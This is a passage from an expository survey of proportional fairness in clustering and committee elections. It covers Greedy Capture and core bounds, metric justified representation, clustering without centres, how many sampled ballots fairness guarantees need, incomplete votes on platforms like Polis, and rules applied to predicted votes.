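| a1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| a2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| a3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With three centres in total, one trio gets at most one centre. If that centre is x1, points a1 and a2 would both halve their distance by switching to x3, and two points form a quota. The same happens with x2 or x3. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a factor below 2 on every data set. The theorem that the core is never empty does not apply here, because it concerns approval ballots and these points rank the centres.

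### How Greedy Capture works

Chen and colleagues also found an algorithm that always comes close to this limit. It is called Greedy Capture and has four steps:

1. Grow a ball around every possible centre, all at the same speed, starting from radius 0.
2. When a ball contains at least n/k uncaptured points, open its centre and mark those points as captured.
3. Keep growing the balls of open centres, and let them capture any other points they reach.
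4. Stop when no uncaptured points remain.

Each opening uses up at least n/k points, so the algorithm opens at most k centres. In the 100-point example, it opens centres at 0, 1 and 2 immediately, and the ball around position 2 eventually captures the isolated points. The remaining fourth centre can go anywhere, since adding a centre never increases any point's distance to its nearest centre.

To see how unfair the result can be, suppose that a group of at least n/k points would prefer a centre y that the algorithm did not open. Let f be the member farthest from y, and let r be the distance between them. When the balls reached radius r, the ball around y covered the whole group, so the algorithm would have opened y if no member had already been captured. An open centre x must therefore have captured some member i by then, so x is at most r away from i.

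This limits how much the group can gain. Let z = r / d(i, y). Switching to y brings i closer by a factor of at most z, because i already has a centre within r. By the triangle inequality, the distance from f to x is at most r + d(i, y) + r. Since f is exactly r away from y, switching brings f closer by a factor of at most 2 + 1/z. The group's objection counts only if every member gains by a factor of more than α, so the smaller of the two limits applies. As z grows, the first limit rises and the second falls, so the smaller one is largest where they are equal. Solving z = 2 + 1/z gives z = 1 + √2, or about 2.414. Greedy Capture's result is therefore always in the (1 + √2)-core.

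Greedy Capture can perform this badly. Suppose the quota is two points, and a1 and a2 are at distances 1 and 0.414 from a centre x1. Another centre, x2, is just under 1 away from a2 and a3, and 2.414 away from a1. Greedy Capture opens x2 just before it would have opened x1, so a2 no longer counts towards x1's quota. Switching to x1 would reduce the distance from both a1 and a2 to their centre by a factor of almost 2.414.

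Greedy Capture does not try to minimize total distance. Chen and colleagues note that if two clear clusters contain 40% and 60% of the data, it may put both of its centres in the larger one. They therefore added fairness as a constraint to a standard method for minimizing total distance. If some clustering in the ρ-core has total distance c, their method finds a clustering with total distance at most 8c. However, they prove that this clustering is fair only to within a factor of 27(1 + ρ) + 1, which is 55 even when an exactly fair clustering (ρ = 1) exists.

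### Closing the gap between 2 and 2.414

For seven years, researchers knew only that the best factor for general distances lay between 2 and 2.414. In June 2026, *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh) raised the lower bound to 2.1508.

They simplified the search by looking for single-centre examples in which any majority of points may object. One trio from the table above is such an example, because two of its three points can always object. The original six-point example consists of two distant copies of this trio, with three centres to share. The same construction works for any single-centre example with n points. We make as many distant copies as there are points in the smallest majority and allow n centres in total. That is too few to put two in every copy, so some copy has at most one centre. A majority of the points in that copy will object,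 and this majority is large enough to meet the Hare quota of the combined example.

For a given α, the researchers draw an arrow from one possible centre to another if a majority of points is more than α times closer to the second. If every centre has an outgoing arrow, no choice is in the core, and following the arrows eventually leads to a cycle. They then used a computer to search for distances that allow such a cycle at the highest possible α. With three or four possible centres the limit is exactly 2, with five it is 2.0775, and with six it is 2.1019. A larger search gave 2.1508.

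These examples rely on points whose own locations are not available as centres. In many applications those locations are available, for instance when a few people must represent a larger population. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) proved in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* that the best factor is then exactly 2. This holds even for the Droop quota, and the centres can always be data points.

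The proof first finds a fair solution that allows fractions of centres. It treats the k centres as one unit of mass spread over the possible locations. A group with a share w of the points may propose any arrangement with a total mass of w. An arrangement is better for a point if it gives the point a smaller radius, the distance within which a fixed amount of mass lies. This amount equals the share of the smallest group that exceeds 1/(k+1) of the points. Scarf's theorem, a 1967 result in game theory, gives a condition under which some outcome exists that no coalition can improve for all its members. The condition holds here, so there is an arrangement of the mass that no group can replace with one that gives every member a smaller radius.

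A greedy procedure turns this arrangement into whole centres. It goes through the points from the smallest radius to the largest and chooses a point as a centre if the ball of that radius around it shares no possible centre with the ball of any point chosen earlier. The chosen balls do not overlap, and each contains more than 1/(k+1) of the mass, so there are at most k of them. The ball of every other point overlaps that of a chosen point with an equal or smaller radius, so every point has a centre within twice its own radius.

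Suppose that a Droop quota of points had a possible centre more than twice as close to each of them. That centre would lie strictly inside every member's radius. Putting the group's whole mass there would therefore reduce all their radii, which contradicts the choice of arrangement.

OpenAI's model ChatGPT-5.6 Sol generated this proof. Cookson and colleagues first asked it for the general theorem, but it failed after many attempts. They then asked about a single centre, and it produced a simple proof that solved a linear program and rounded the result. For the general theorem, they gave the model the single-centre proof and suggested that it look for an object resembling the exact core and round that. It then found the proof through Scarf's theorem, and the researchers checked and rewrote the proof.

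The theorem shows that a 2-core clustering exists but does not give a fast way to find one, because computing the solutions that Scarf's theorem guarantees is hard in general. Greedy Capture runs fast when the list of possible centres is finite. It also achieves a factor of 2 for straight-line distances if centres can go anywhere. When the locations of some points are not available as centres, the best factor is known only to lie between 2.1508 and 2.414.

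### Metric versions of justified representation

Several groups of researchers independently proposed fairness conditions for clustering. One of these, individual fairness, gives every point i a radius r(i), the smallest distance within which there are n/k points, counting i itself. The clustering must put a centre within β · r(i) of every point i. If the centres are parks, a resident of a dense city is entitled to a closer one than a resident of the countryside. The smallest β that can always be achieved is 2.

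Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, proved that individual and proportional fairness imply each other up to a constant when every data point is a possible centre. A clustering in the α-core satisfies individual fairness with factor 1 + α. Conversely, a clustering that satisfies individual fairness with factor β is in the 2β-core. An algorithm designed for one condition therefore also gives a guarantee for the other, and neither conversion can be improved.

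The two researchers also applied JR to distances and found one condition that leads to good factors for both. For any distance t, let each point approve every possible centre within t. A clustering satisfies metric JR (mJR) if, for every t, it provides JR in the resulting approval election. So whenever n/k points are within t of the same possible centre, at least one of them must have a chosen centre within t.

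Greedy Capture always satisfies mJR because, once its balls have grown to radius t, no unopened centre has n/k uncaptured points within t, and every captured point has an open centre within t. Unlike the core, JR transfers to clustering exactly, because it depends only on whether a centre is within each distance threshold, not on how close it is.

mJR implies individual fairness with a factor of 2. The n/k points nearest to i, including i itself, all lie within r(i) of i, and i is a possible centre. By mJR, one of these points therefore has a chosen centre within r(i), and by the triangle inequality that centre is at most 2 · r(i) from i. Converting Greedy Capture's factor of 2.414 would have given a weaker factor of 3.414. Every mJR clustering is also in the (1 + √2)-core, by a proof like the one for Greedy Capture.

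A third condition, which some papers also call the core, compares total distances. A group has an objection if one new centre would reduce the sum of its members' distances by more than a given factor. To make the condition achievable, it applies only to groups at least γ times the size of a quota, for some γ > 1. An mJR clustering then satisfies it with a factor of 2γ/(γ − 1), which is 4 when γ = 2.

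A guarantee based on a group's total distance can hold even when a whole group is excluded. *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation* (Kalayci and Kempe, 2026) gives an example with ten centres and ten towns of ten residents each, where any two towns are one unit apart. If one town gets two centres and another gets none, the excluded residents form a full quota, and each one's distance could fall from 1 to 0, so the clustering is in no α-core. With γ = 2, however, an objecting group needs twenty people, at least ten of whom already have a centre in their town. Replacing their centres with one in the excluded town would add at least as much distance for them as it would remove for the others, so no group can object.

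Metric versions of stronger axioms work in the same way. Metric PJR (mPJR) requires that if all points in a group of ℓ quotas are within distance t of the same ℓ possible centres, at least ℓ chosen centres are each within t of at least one member of the group. If we place the voters of the 60/30/10 election at three distant locations, each with ten possible centres, mPJR requires six centres at the first location, three at the second and one at the third. mJR requires only one at each location, and the other seven can go anywhere. Kellerhals and Peters consider mJR more sensible for ordinary clustering, where a second centre at the same place adds nothing. They recommend mPJR for cases such as citizens' assemblies, whose members go on to vote.

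The Expanding Approvals Rule satisfies mPJR if its approvals expand by distance instead of by rank. The rule selects an unchosen centre as soon as the points within the current distance of it have enough budget left between them to pay for it. mPJR holds however the payment is divided among those points.

### What rankings achieve without distances

A voter can usually say which of two candidates is closer to their views, but not by how much. The Expanding Approvals Rule in its original form needs only such rankings. Kalayci and Kempe compare what the two versions guarantee about the underlying distances:

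| Guarantee | Factor with distances | Factor with rankings only |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 2.41 | 5.70 |
| Individual fairness | 2 | 6.70 |
| mPJR | 1 | 3 |
| Core for the q-th nearest centre, for every q | 5 | 7.61 |

The 6.70 is the proportional fairness factor plus 1, which follows from their conversion, although they list a looser value of 11.41. The last row covers objections from voters who want several representatives nearby and judge a committee by how close its q-th nearest member is to them.

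The factor of 3 comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose that every member of a group is within distance t of the same ℓ candidates and ranks all ℓ in their top ten, and that one member, v, ranks one of them exactly tenth. Then v's whole top ten is within t of v. Any other member is within t of a shared candidate, which is within t of v, so each of v's top ten is within 3t of that member. Since the member has at least ten candidates within 3t, their own top ten must also be within 3t. A rule that gives the group ℓ winners from its members' top tens therefore gives it ℓ winners within 3t.

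Using distances does not always lead to a better choice than using rankings. Kalayci and Kempe give an example with two seats, four voters at positions 0, 4, 8 and 12 on a line, and three candidates at 3, 6 and just below 9. The distance version elects the candidates at 6 and 9. The voters at 0 and 4 form a quota, but each is twice as far from the candidate at 6 as from their shared favourite at 3. The ranking version elects the candidates at 3 and 9, so every voter's first choice wins.

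### Clustering without centres

Some clustering applications have no centres. In clustered federated learning, for example, organizations form groups, and each group trains a shared model without pooling its data. A member benefits if the others have similar data. *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (Caragiannis, Micha and Shah, 2024) adapts the core to this setting. Each point has a loss that depends on the other members of its cluster. A partition of n points into k clusters is in the α-core if no group of at least n/k points could form a new cluster that reduces every member's loss by a factor of more than α.

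This breaks a property that Greedy Capture relies on, which is that a centre can serve an extra point without making the others worse off. An extra member can make a cluster worse for every point in it. The adapted algorithm therefore grows balls around the data points themselves and stops each ball as soon as it has captured n/k points. Points cannot later switch to a cluster they would prefer, because joining it might make its members worse off.

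How much of the guarantee remains depends on the loss. If losses can be arbitrary numbers, no finite α can be guaranteed. Caragiannis and colleagues prove this with an example of two clusters and four people, one of whom nobody wants to join. Each of the other three wants to be in a pair, and their favourite partners form a cycle, so some pair always gains by leaving to form its own cluster.

If a point's loss is its average distance to the members of its cluster, no factor below 1.366 is always achievable. Greedy Capture is proved to achieve a factor of 2⌈n/k⌉ − 3, which is 47 for clusters of 25 points and gets worse as the data set grows. The factor falls to 4 if the guarantee only has to cover groups of at least two quotas. It is not known whether any constant factor is possible for groups of one quota.

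Under maximum loss, where only the most distant fellow member counts, Greedy Capture achieves a factor of 2. An exact core clustering always exists for points on a line, but Caragiannis and colleagues could not tell whether one always exists in general. *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty* (Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues, 2025) showed that it need not. The smallest example in the paper has nine points and three clusters. One point is so far away that any other point in its cluster has a very large loss. However the other eight are clustered, some group of three can leave and reduce each member's loss by a factor of at least 2^(1/5), about 1.149. A similar example with points in a plane gives a factor of 1.138. The best factor that can be guaranteed for maximum loss therefore lies between 1.149 and 2.

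Full justified representation (FJR) does better, because Caragiannis and colleagues proved that some partition always satisfies it, even for arbitrary losses. Under FJR, a group has a valid objection only if the highest loss in its proposed cluster is below the lowest loss that any member has now. Their method repeatedly finds the group of at least n/k remaining points whose highest loss is lowest, and makes it a cluster. When the first member of any potential objecting group joins a cluster, the whole group is still available, so the chosen cluster's highest loss is no higher than the group's own would have been. That member's loss is therefore no higher than the highest loss in the proposed cluster, so the group has no valid objection.

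Finding the best group at each step is NP-hard, but Greedy Capture finds groups good enough to satisfy FJR within a factor of 4 for average loss and 2 for maximum loss. The same technique can estimate, within the same factors, how far any given partition is from FJR, but no comparable test is known for the core.

A point's loss can also depend on both the centre and the other members of its cluster, just as students in a class project may care about both the topic and their teammates. *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (Cookson, Shah and Yu, 2026) adds a point's distance to the centre to its largest distance to a fellow member, and allows the two distances to use different measures. Neither version of Greedy Capture works for this combined loss. The paper uses a new algorithm to prove that a 3-core clustering always exists, and shows that a factor of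 about 6.46 is achievable in polynomial time. Exact FJR is again always possible.

### Results on real data

Chen and colleagues compared their algorithms with k-means++, a common version of k-means that picks random starting centres but tends to spread them out. Besides Greedy Capture, they tested a search called Local Capture. It starts with random centres and looks for a possible centre that would give a quota of points a valid objection at some target factor. It then replaces the current centre used by the fewest points with this new one, and repeats. The search may never end, but if it does, the result achieves the target.

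On measurements of 150 iris flowers, k-means++ and Local Capture always found exactly proportional solutions, with similar values of the k-means objective. On records of 768 diabetes patients, k-means++ sometimes failed to find an exactly proportional solution, while Local Capture always stayed below a factor of 1.01. Greedy Capture was less fair than k-means++ on both data sets. Greedy Capture's guarantee limits how unfair it can be, but a method with no guarantee can do better on easy data.

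The third data set, KDD, contains records of network traffic, of which the researchers used 100,000. Local Capture was three to four orders of magnitude better than k-means++ on fairness and three to four orders of magnitude worse on the k-means objective. Chen and colleagues suspect that extreme outliers are the reason, as in the 100-point example. For up to ten clusters, at most three extra centres were enough for a single clustering to come within a factor of 1.2 of Local Capture's fairness and 1.5 of the k-means++ objective.

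Caragiannis and colleagues tested Greedy Capture for clustering without centres on the iris and diabetes data and on a census data set of 32,561 people, using repeated samples of 100 people from the two larger sets. It was much fairer than k-means++ and the related method k-medoids by both the core and FJR, for both average and maximum loss. Its FJR factor stayed close to 1, well below the proved limits of 4 and 2. Its score on three standard measures of clustering cost was always less than twice that of the other two methods.

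### Do data points have claims?

Proportional elections rest on the idea that voters have a claim to representation, which iris flowers and network records do not have. For such data, the α-core only describes how well the centres cover the dense parts, and that may not be what the user needs. The KDD data contain normal traffic and 22 types of attack, but normal traffic and two of the attacks make up 98.3% of the records. With 50 clusters, the quota for a centre is 2% of the data, so the other twenty types of attack fall short even when combined. An analyst looking for unusual attacks may prefer k-means, because it gives so much weight to distant points.

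The objection is much weaker when each point stands for a person and distance measures a loss to that person. Residents may have to travel to a park, for example, and organizations may receive a poor model because their partners' data are unlike their own. Chen and colleagues stress that the guarantee covers every large group, so nobody has to list protected groups or record anyone's race or sex. But it protects a minority only if its members are close together in the data, because members scattered among everyone else have no common centre to propose.

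Even people do not always benefit from being close to a centre. The theory assumes that individuals want their cluster to describe them accurately. Patients in a medical study probably do, but if a lender clusters applicants to set interest rates, an applicant with a high risk of default would gain from being grouped with safer ones.

Whoever prepares the data also decides what counts as close, whether the points are census records or opinion texts placed in a metric space. Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't affect which groups have valid objections, but changing the unit of a single feature can. The census experiment used age, working hours, capital gains and sex, among other features. If the researchers had measured age in months instead of years, every age gap would have been twelve times larger, and different groups might have had valid objections.

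## How much preference data does a guarantee need?

The proofs assume complete ballots, but a system may collect votes from only some of the people, show each person only a few of the options, or use a model to predict the votes.

### Asking only some of the people

Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, asks how many randomly chosen voters a rule must hear from to find a committee that is fair to everyone, including the people it did not ask. Kehne describes the population by the share of people who would cast each possible ballot. A committee then provides JR if, for every losing candidate c,

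share of people who approve c and have no approved member on the committee < 1/(k+1) + ε.

Standard JR uses the Hare quota, which sets ε to 1/(k(k+1)) and makes the right-hand side 1/k. Droop JR requires the inequality to hold for every ε above zero.

No rule can guarantee this with certainty from a sample alone, because the sample might miss a whole group. Kehne therefore says that a rule satisfies an axiom with t ballots and failure probability δ if, for every possible population, it selects a suitable committee with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of t ballots. The smallest t that works is the axiom's sample complexity.

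Sampling can work because JR leaves some slack. With ten seats, JR protects groups of 10% of the population, but rules exist that protect every group above 1/11, or about 9.1%. A rule that works from a sample can therefore misjudge a group's size by up to 0.9 percentage points without breaking JR. With k seats, the slack is about 1/k². Measuring a share to within ε takes about 1/ε² ballots, so measuring one share to within 1/k² takes about k⁴ ballots.

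The greedy method for JR repeatedly elects the candidate with the most unrepresented supporters. It must measure this support k times, with fresh ballots each time because the earlier choices depended on the old ones. This brings the total to about k⁵ ballots. Choosing the committee with the best PAV score in a sample also takes about k⁵ ballots, because it compares so many committees that some will score well by chance unless the sample is large.

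Kehne's new rule satisfies EJR+ with about k⁴ ballots. It starts with the committee that has the highest PAV score on a sample of ballots, but tolerates an error about √k times larger than the final target. This reduces the number of ballots by a factor of k, since that number is inversely proportional to the square of the error. The rule then looks for improvements by exchanging about k^(1/4) members at once, then k^(1/8), and so on down to two. There are far fewer possible exchanges than committees, so the rule can compare exchanges more precisely without using more ballots.

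Kehne also proves that even JR sometimes requires on the order of k³ ballots. For ten seats, the hard case has eleven groups, each approving only its own candidate. One group makes up 10% of the population and the others 9% each. Only the largest group reaches the quota, so a committee fails JR only if it leaves out that group's candidate. The best possible rule leaves out whichever candidate has the fewest votes in the sample. In 1,000 ballots, the largest group has 100 votes on average and each other group has 90, with typical random deviations of nine or ten, so the largest group can come last by chance. This is rare, and even a random committee would satisfy JR ten times out of eleven, so the k³ bound applies only if the failure probability must be below roughly 1/k².

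JR needs less data than near-maximal coverage. Coverage is the share of voters with at least one representative, and the Chamberlin–Courant rule maximizes it. Any committee within 1/k² of the best possible coverage provides JR, but finding one takes on the order of k⁵ ballots, and no method can do better. In the hard cases for coverage, many slightly worse choices add up to a large loss across the committee. Such losses violate JR only if some losing candidate has a full quota of unrepresented supporters.

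| Goal | Growth | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JR, lower bound | k³ | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| EJR+, Kehne's rule | k⁴ | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Coverage within 1/k² of the best | k⁵ | 100,000 | 3,200,000 |

These figures show only how fast the requirement grows, because they leave out constants and logarithms. The omitted factors are large. For JR by way of coverage, Kehne's proof gives an explicit number of ballots that is enough:

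2k⁴ × (k ln m + ln(1/δ)),

where m is the number of candidates. With ten seats, 50 candidates and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 840,000. The same kind of calculation gives about 11 million ballots for EJR+ with PAV. The first stage of the k⁴ rule alone would take about 55 billion, because its formula contains a high power of log k. With these constants, the new rule would need fewer ballots than PAV only for committees of more than a billion members. Its value is to show that k⁵ is not a barrier for EJR+. Kehne sees no strong reason to think that either k³ or k⁴ is the true rate.

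Real elections seem to be much easier. Kehne drew samples of 10 to 250 ballots from five participatory budgeting elections in Warsaw and Amsterdam, ignoring the projects' costs. The chance of satisfying JR or EJR+ rose with the sample size much faster than the theory requires, even though several tests had suggested that these elections would be difficult. Sequential PAV, a greedy version of PAV without the same guarantees, often did as well as PAV itself. The Method of Equal Shares often needed more ballots. Maximizing coverage did surprisingly badly on EJR+, often worse than approval voting.

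The theory partly explains this. About k² ballots are enough for JR if a fixed share of the population supports some candidate, or if some committee represents almost everyone. An election can require more than about k³ ballots only if it resembles the hard case, where each member of some committee has close to a full quota of supporters and shares them with few of the other members.

### No slack and more slack

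No number of sampled ballots can guarantee Droop JR. The largest of the eleven groups could be just above 1/11 of the population and the others just below. For any planned sample size, the difference could be too small to detect, and a rule can then do little better than leave out a candidate at random. In a finite population, even one missing ballot can matter. With ten groups of 11 voters and one of 12, only the group of 12 reaches the Droop quota. If the missing ballot comes from that group, all eleven groups appear to be the same size.

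Checking a finished committee presents the same difficulty. Checking JR takes one count per candidate when all the ballots are available, but no sample size fixed in advance is always enough, because a losing candidate's count may lie just above or just below the quota. A sample can only distinguish committees that satisfy Droop JR from those that fail ordinary JR.

A slightly weaker guarantee needs far fewer ballots. If it protected groups of 12% instead of 10%, the gap to the Droop quota would grow from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, so the number of ballots needed would fall by a factor of about ten. If the protected size is a fixed percentage above the Hare quota, about k² ballots are enough. Anyone working from a sample should probably promise this weaker version, because they are more likely to keep it.

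Chen and colleagues used the same kind of slack for clustering. According to Kehne's summary, about k/ε² sampled points are enough to find k proportionally fair centres if a group can object only when it exceeds the usual quota by a share ε of the population. With ten centres and an ε of 2%, that is 25,000 points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

### When the list of candidates is long or endless

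The number of candidates matters less than the number of seats. The bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 50 candidates to 5,000 slightly more than doubles the preference data required.

Some growth is unavoidable, however. Suppose that a population consists of 100 equally common types of voter and that, for every set of ten types, there is a candidate whom exactly those types approve. That makes about 17 trillion candidates for ten seats. If a sample contains only 50 of the types, a rule can choose ten candidates who together represent all 50. But the sample doesn't show which unseen types these candidates also represent, and on average about 17 of the unseen types will have no representative. Some losing candidate is approved by ten of those 17 types, who make up 10% of the population, so the committee violates JR.

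With more types, the same construction makes any fixed sample size too small. A guarantee for an unlimited list of candidates therefore needs some restriction on how approvals can vary. One such restriction is to assume that voters and candidates are points in a low-dimensional space, and that voters approve every candidate within some distance. Log k then replaces log m in the bound for PAV and coverage. The proof uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a set of options is. It is the largest number of yes-or-no questions for which the options can produce every possible pattern of answers.

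Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, builds a general theory of sampled preferences on this measure. People have views on a possibly infinite set of issues, each with two possible answers. The system sees randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue, and has to choose one answer to every issue from a limited set C of permitted combinations. For a language model, the pairs are annotators' choices between two answers, and C contains whatever combinations of choices a trained model could produce. Qiu proves that it is enough to have

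(c/ε²) × VC(C) × (log VC(C) + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

pairs, for some constant c. With probability at least 1 − δ, every combination in C then agrees with the sample about as often as it agrees with the population, to within ε. The combination that fits the sample best is therefore within 2ε of the best possible for the population, and the number of issues plays no part.

This result concerns average agreement, so it doesn't protect groups. If 60% of people give one answer to every question and 40% give the opposite answer, the best combination matches the 60% every time. A guarantee to groups also requires a record of who made each judgment, which the sampled pairs don't have to include. For issues with three or more outcomes, Qiu proves that sampling also leaves conflicts between axioms like those in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for ranking options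 can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

### Whose preferences the sample represents

Citizens' assemblies also rely on sampling, since a few randomly selected people deliberate on behalf of everyone. Kehne notes that most recent research on them fixes the size of the panel, requires it to be representative in specified ways, and then makes people's chances of selection as equal as possible. Two studies from 2025 instead examine plain random selection. Ebadian and Micha studied how well it represents people proportionally when their preferences depend on distances. Brustle and colleagues asked how likely a decision that is fair to the panel is to be fair to the population. For budgets, they bounded the chance that an allocation in an approximate core for the panel is also in a somewhat looser approximate core for the population.

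These guarantees cover only the population the sample is drawn from. Kehne points out that if some people are more likely to vote than others, the committee represents the population weighted by those probabilities. The same applies to annotators. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's users share some view, which would entitle them to one of ten seats, but they are half as likely as other users to become annotators. They then make up only 5.3% of the annotators, too few for JR to guarantee them anything. Collecting more annotations would not help, because it would only measure the annotators' views more precisely. The developer would have to recruit differently or give this group's ballots more weight, and both require knowing which group is underrepresented.

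### When each person judges only a few options

Polis is an online platform for public consultations, where participants write comments and vote on each other's. In a Taiwanese discussion about ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about 5% of them. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) treats the comments as candidates and a shortlist of k comments as the committee. Polis lists the comments with the most support among the people who saw them, which is a form of approval voting. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, the list may contain only comments from the first set. Polis has a second method that looks for clusters of participants, but it has no formal guarantee.

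To guarantee JR, a platform needs to know how approvals overlap as well as how much support each comment has. Suppose that half the participants approve only comment 1 and the other half approve comments 2 and 3. All three comments have 50% support, but a shortlist of two satisfies JR only if it includes comment 1. To find this out, the platform needs people who have voted on at least two of the three. If it fixes in advance which comments each person sees, it has to cover a large share of all pairs, and 197 comments form 19,306 pairs. Longer shortlists can depend on overlaps between more comments. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some lengths, a fixed plan needs on the order of m¹¹ queries, where m is the number of comments. For 197 comments, m¹¹ has 26 digits.

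Their algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers. It keeps a provisional shortlist and shows all of it to each new participant, along with a few other comments, to estimate how much each of the others would add to the PAV score. It then swaps in the comment that would add the most and drops the one whose removal lowers the score least. It stops when no comment would add as much as 1/k of a point per voter. The shortlist then satisfies EJR, because any group denied the representation EJR guarantees would share a comment that adds at least that much.

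Suppose the platform wants ten of the 197 comments and shows 20 at a time. If each query revealed the whole population's views on those 20, the algorithm would need at most 5,565 queries. But a query reveals only one person's votes, so the same question has to go to many people. Under the paper's formula, 95% certainty of EJR then requires about 600 billion participants, or about 350 million if only groups twice as large need protection.

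A more efficient version works with far fewer people in practice. It reuses earlier votes, shows promising comments more often and makes a swap as soon as there is strong enough evidence of an improvement. Halpern and colleagues tested it on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 participants, who each voted on 20 comments. In 83% of the tests, the shortlist met a condition that is sufficient for EJR. In the rest, it still guaranteed the same protection to groups a third larger. Approval voting missed the condition in 38% of the tests, even with access to every vote. The researchers had to predict the votes missing from the data, and they removed comments that more than 60% of participants approved because these make EJR trivial to satisfy.

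Another test combined votes from two Reddit communities at opposite ends of US politics. When approval voting chose ten comments, about a quarter of users approved of at most one of them. With access to all the votes, the PAV-based search reduced that share to less than a tenth. The version that uses fewer votes came close to the same result with only 20 votes from each of 608 users, on a total of 2,135 comments.

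Brill and Peters also propose adaptive queries. These suit their greedy rule for EJR+, which only requires the number of a candidate's supporters who still have too few representatives. According to Kehne, both approaches need the number of participants to grow at least in proportion to the number of candidates. With complete ballots, it needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

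Better questions can reduce the burden if preferences have a known structure. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) assumes that the candidates lie on a line, so the system can ask whether everyone a voter approves lies within a given stretch of it. A limited number of questions per voter is then enough, on average, for PJR+, a stronger version of PJR. When no more questions are possible, a user can still check a given committee. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) shows how to determine whether a committee provides JR for every way of filling in the missing approvals, or for at least one. In both cases, testing one carefully chosen way of filling them in is enough.

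*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the error in estimating an answer's Borda score from RLHF comparisons when n people each label d pairs. The Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn one. Collecting more labels from the same people reduces the main term of the bound only up to a point, which is about 100 pairs per person when there are ten equally likely answers. After that, only adding more people can reduce it.

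### When a model predicts the votes

A system can fill gaps in the ballots by learning to predict how each person would vote. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) use the term virtual democracy for systems that count these predictions as votes. They built one with a non-profit that decides which organization receives each food donation. The voters are donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each compared about 100 pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance from the donor. The researchers fitted a separate model to each voter's choices. For a new donation, every model ranks hundreds of possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

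Kahng and colleagues wanted a voting rule that would probably give the same result on predicted preferences as on people's true ones. They described prediction errors with the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor φ for every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. Predictions therefore often swap neighbours in a voter's true ranking, but rarely reverse options far apart.

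The Borda count withstands such errors. With m options, it gives m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero for last place. An option seldom moves many places in one predicted ranking, so its average score would change a lot only if many predictions were badly wrong. Kahng and colleagues prove that if the true average scores of two options differ by more than a threshold, which depends on how accurate the predictions are, the chance that the predictions reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, reversals quickly became rarer as the difference in scores grew.

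Rules that satisfy pairwise majority consistency (PMC) can rank the wrong option first when they use predicted preferences. PMC requires that if the majority preferences over all pairs form a ranking, the rule must return that ranking. Suppose there are ten options, and 54% of voters rank x first and y second, while 46% rank y first and x last. Everyone agrees about the order of the rest. A majority therefore prefers x to every other option. Now suppose predictions swap neighbours 10% of the time. In the first group, x and y are neighbours, so a tenth of the predicted rankings put y ahead. In the second group, they are nine places apart and almost never change order. Only about 48.6% of all predicted rankings put x above y, so every PMC rule now ranks y first. More voters make the mistake more certain, because nearly all the errors in ordering x and y favour y. Kahng and colleagues prove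 that such examples exist for every error level φ between 0 and 1.

The Borda count avoids this reversal because it ranks y above x even on the true preferences. On those preferences, y averages 8.46 points, while x averages 4.86 and comes fifth, although 54% of voters rank it first. Someone who considers PMC essential will not want a rule that gives this result, even if it is stable. The food system uses the Borda count, partly because it is easy to explain. When the system recommends a recipient, it shows the average position that each of the four voter groups would give that recipient.

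The proof also assumes that the errors in predicting different people's preferences are independent. Models that all rely on the same seven features may err in the same way, and averaging over more voters does not remove a shared error.

### How many wrong votes a proportional rule can tolerate

The Borda count does not protect minorities, so a virtual election for a committee needs a different rule. In *Properties of Local Search PAV*, Kraiczy and Elkind studied the local search version of PAV, which swaps a committee member for another candidate only if the swap raises the score by at least a set threshold. If the threshold is on the order of n/k², where k is the number of seats, the resulting committee still satisfies EJR when a share of the data on the order of 1/k² changes. For ten seats, 1/k² is 1%. Kehne describes the permitted changes as altered approvals, while *Robust Committee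 Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (2025) describes them as voters joining or leaving.

For exact PAV, such a limit follows from the swap argument. Suppose 1,100 voters fill ten seats, so a quota is 110 voters. On the ballots the rule used, no losing candidate could add more than 1,100/11 = 100 points to the winning committee's score. If the committee violated EJR on the corrected ballots, some losing candidate would add at least 110 points. Correcting one ballot changes the points a candidate would add by at most one, so at least ten ballots, or 0.9%, must be wrong before EJR can fail.

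Predictions could easily contain more errors than that. But the limit assumes the most harmful errors possible, and a particular committee may withstand more. If the best losing candidate would add only 60 points, at least 50 ballots have to be wrong before the guarantee fails. Anyone who holds a virtual election can calculate this margin before relying on the result.

The choice of threshold also affects how much error a local search can tolerate. *A Lower Bound for Local Search Proportional Approval Voting* (Kraiczy and Elkind, 2024) gives an example with 90 voters and three seats. Sixty voters approve c1, c2 and c3, and thirty approve c4 and c5. The search starts with the committee c1, c2 and c3 and a threshold of n/k², or 10 points. Replacing c3 with c4 gains 30 points and loses 20. The net gain of 10 meets the threshold, so the search makes the swap and the minority gets a seat.

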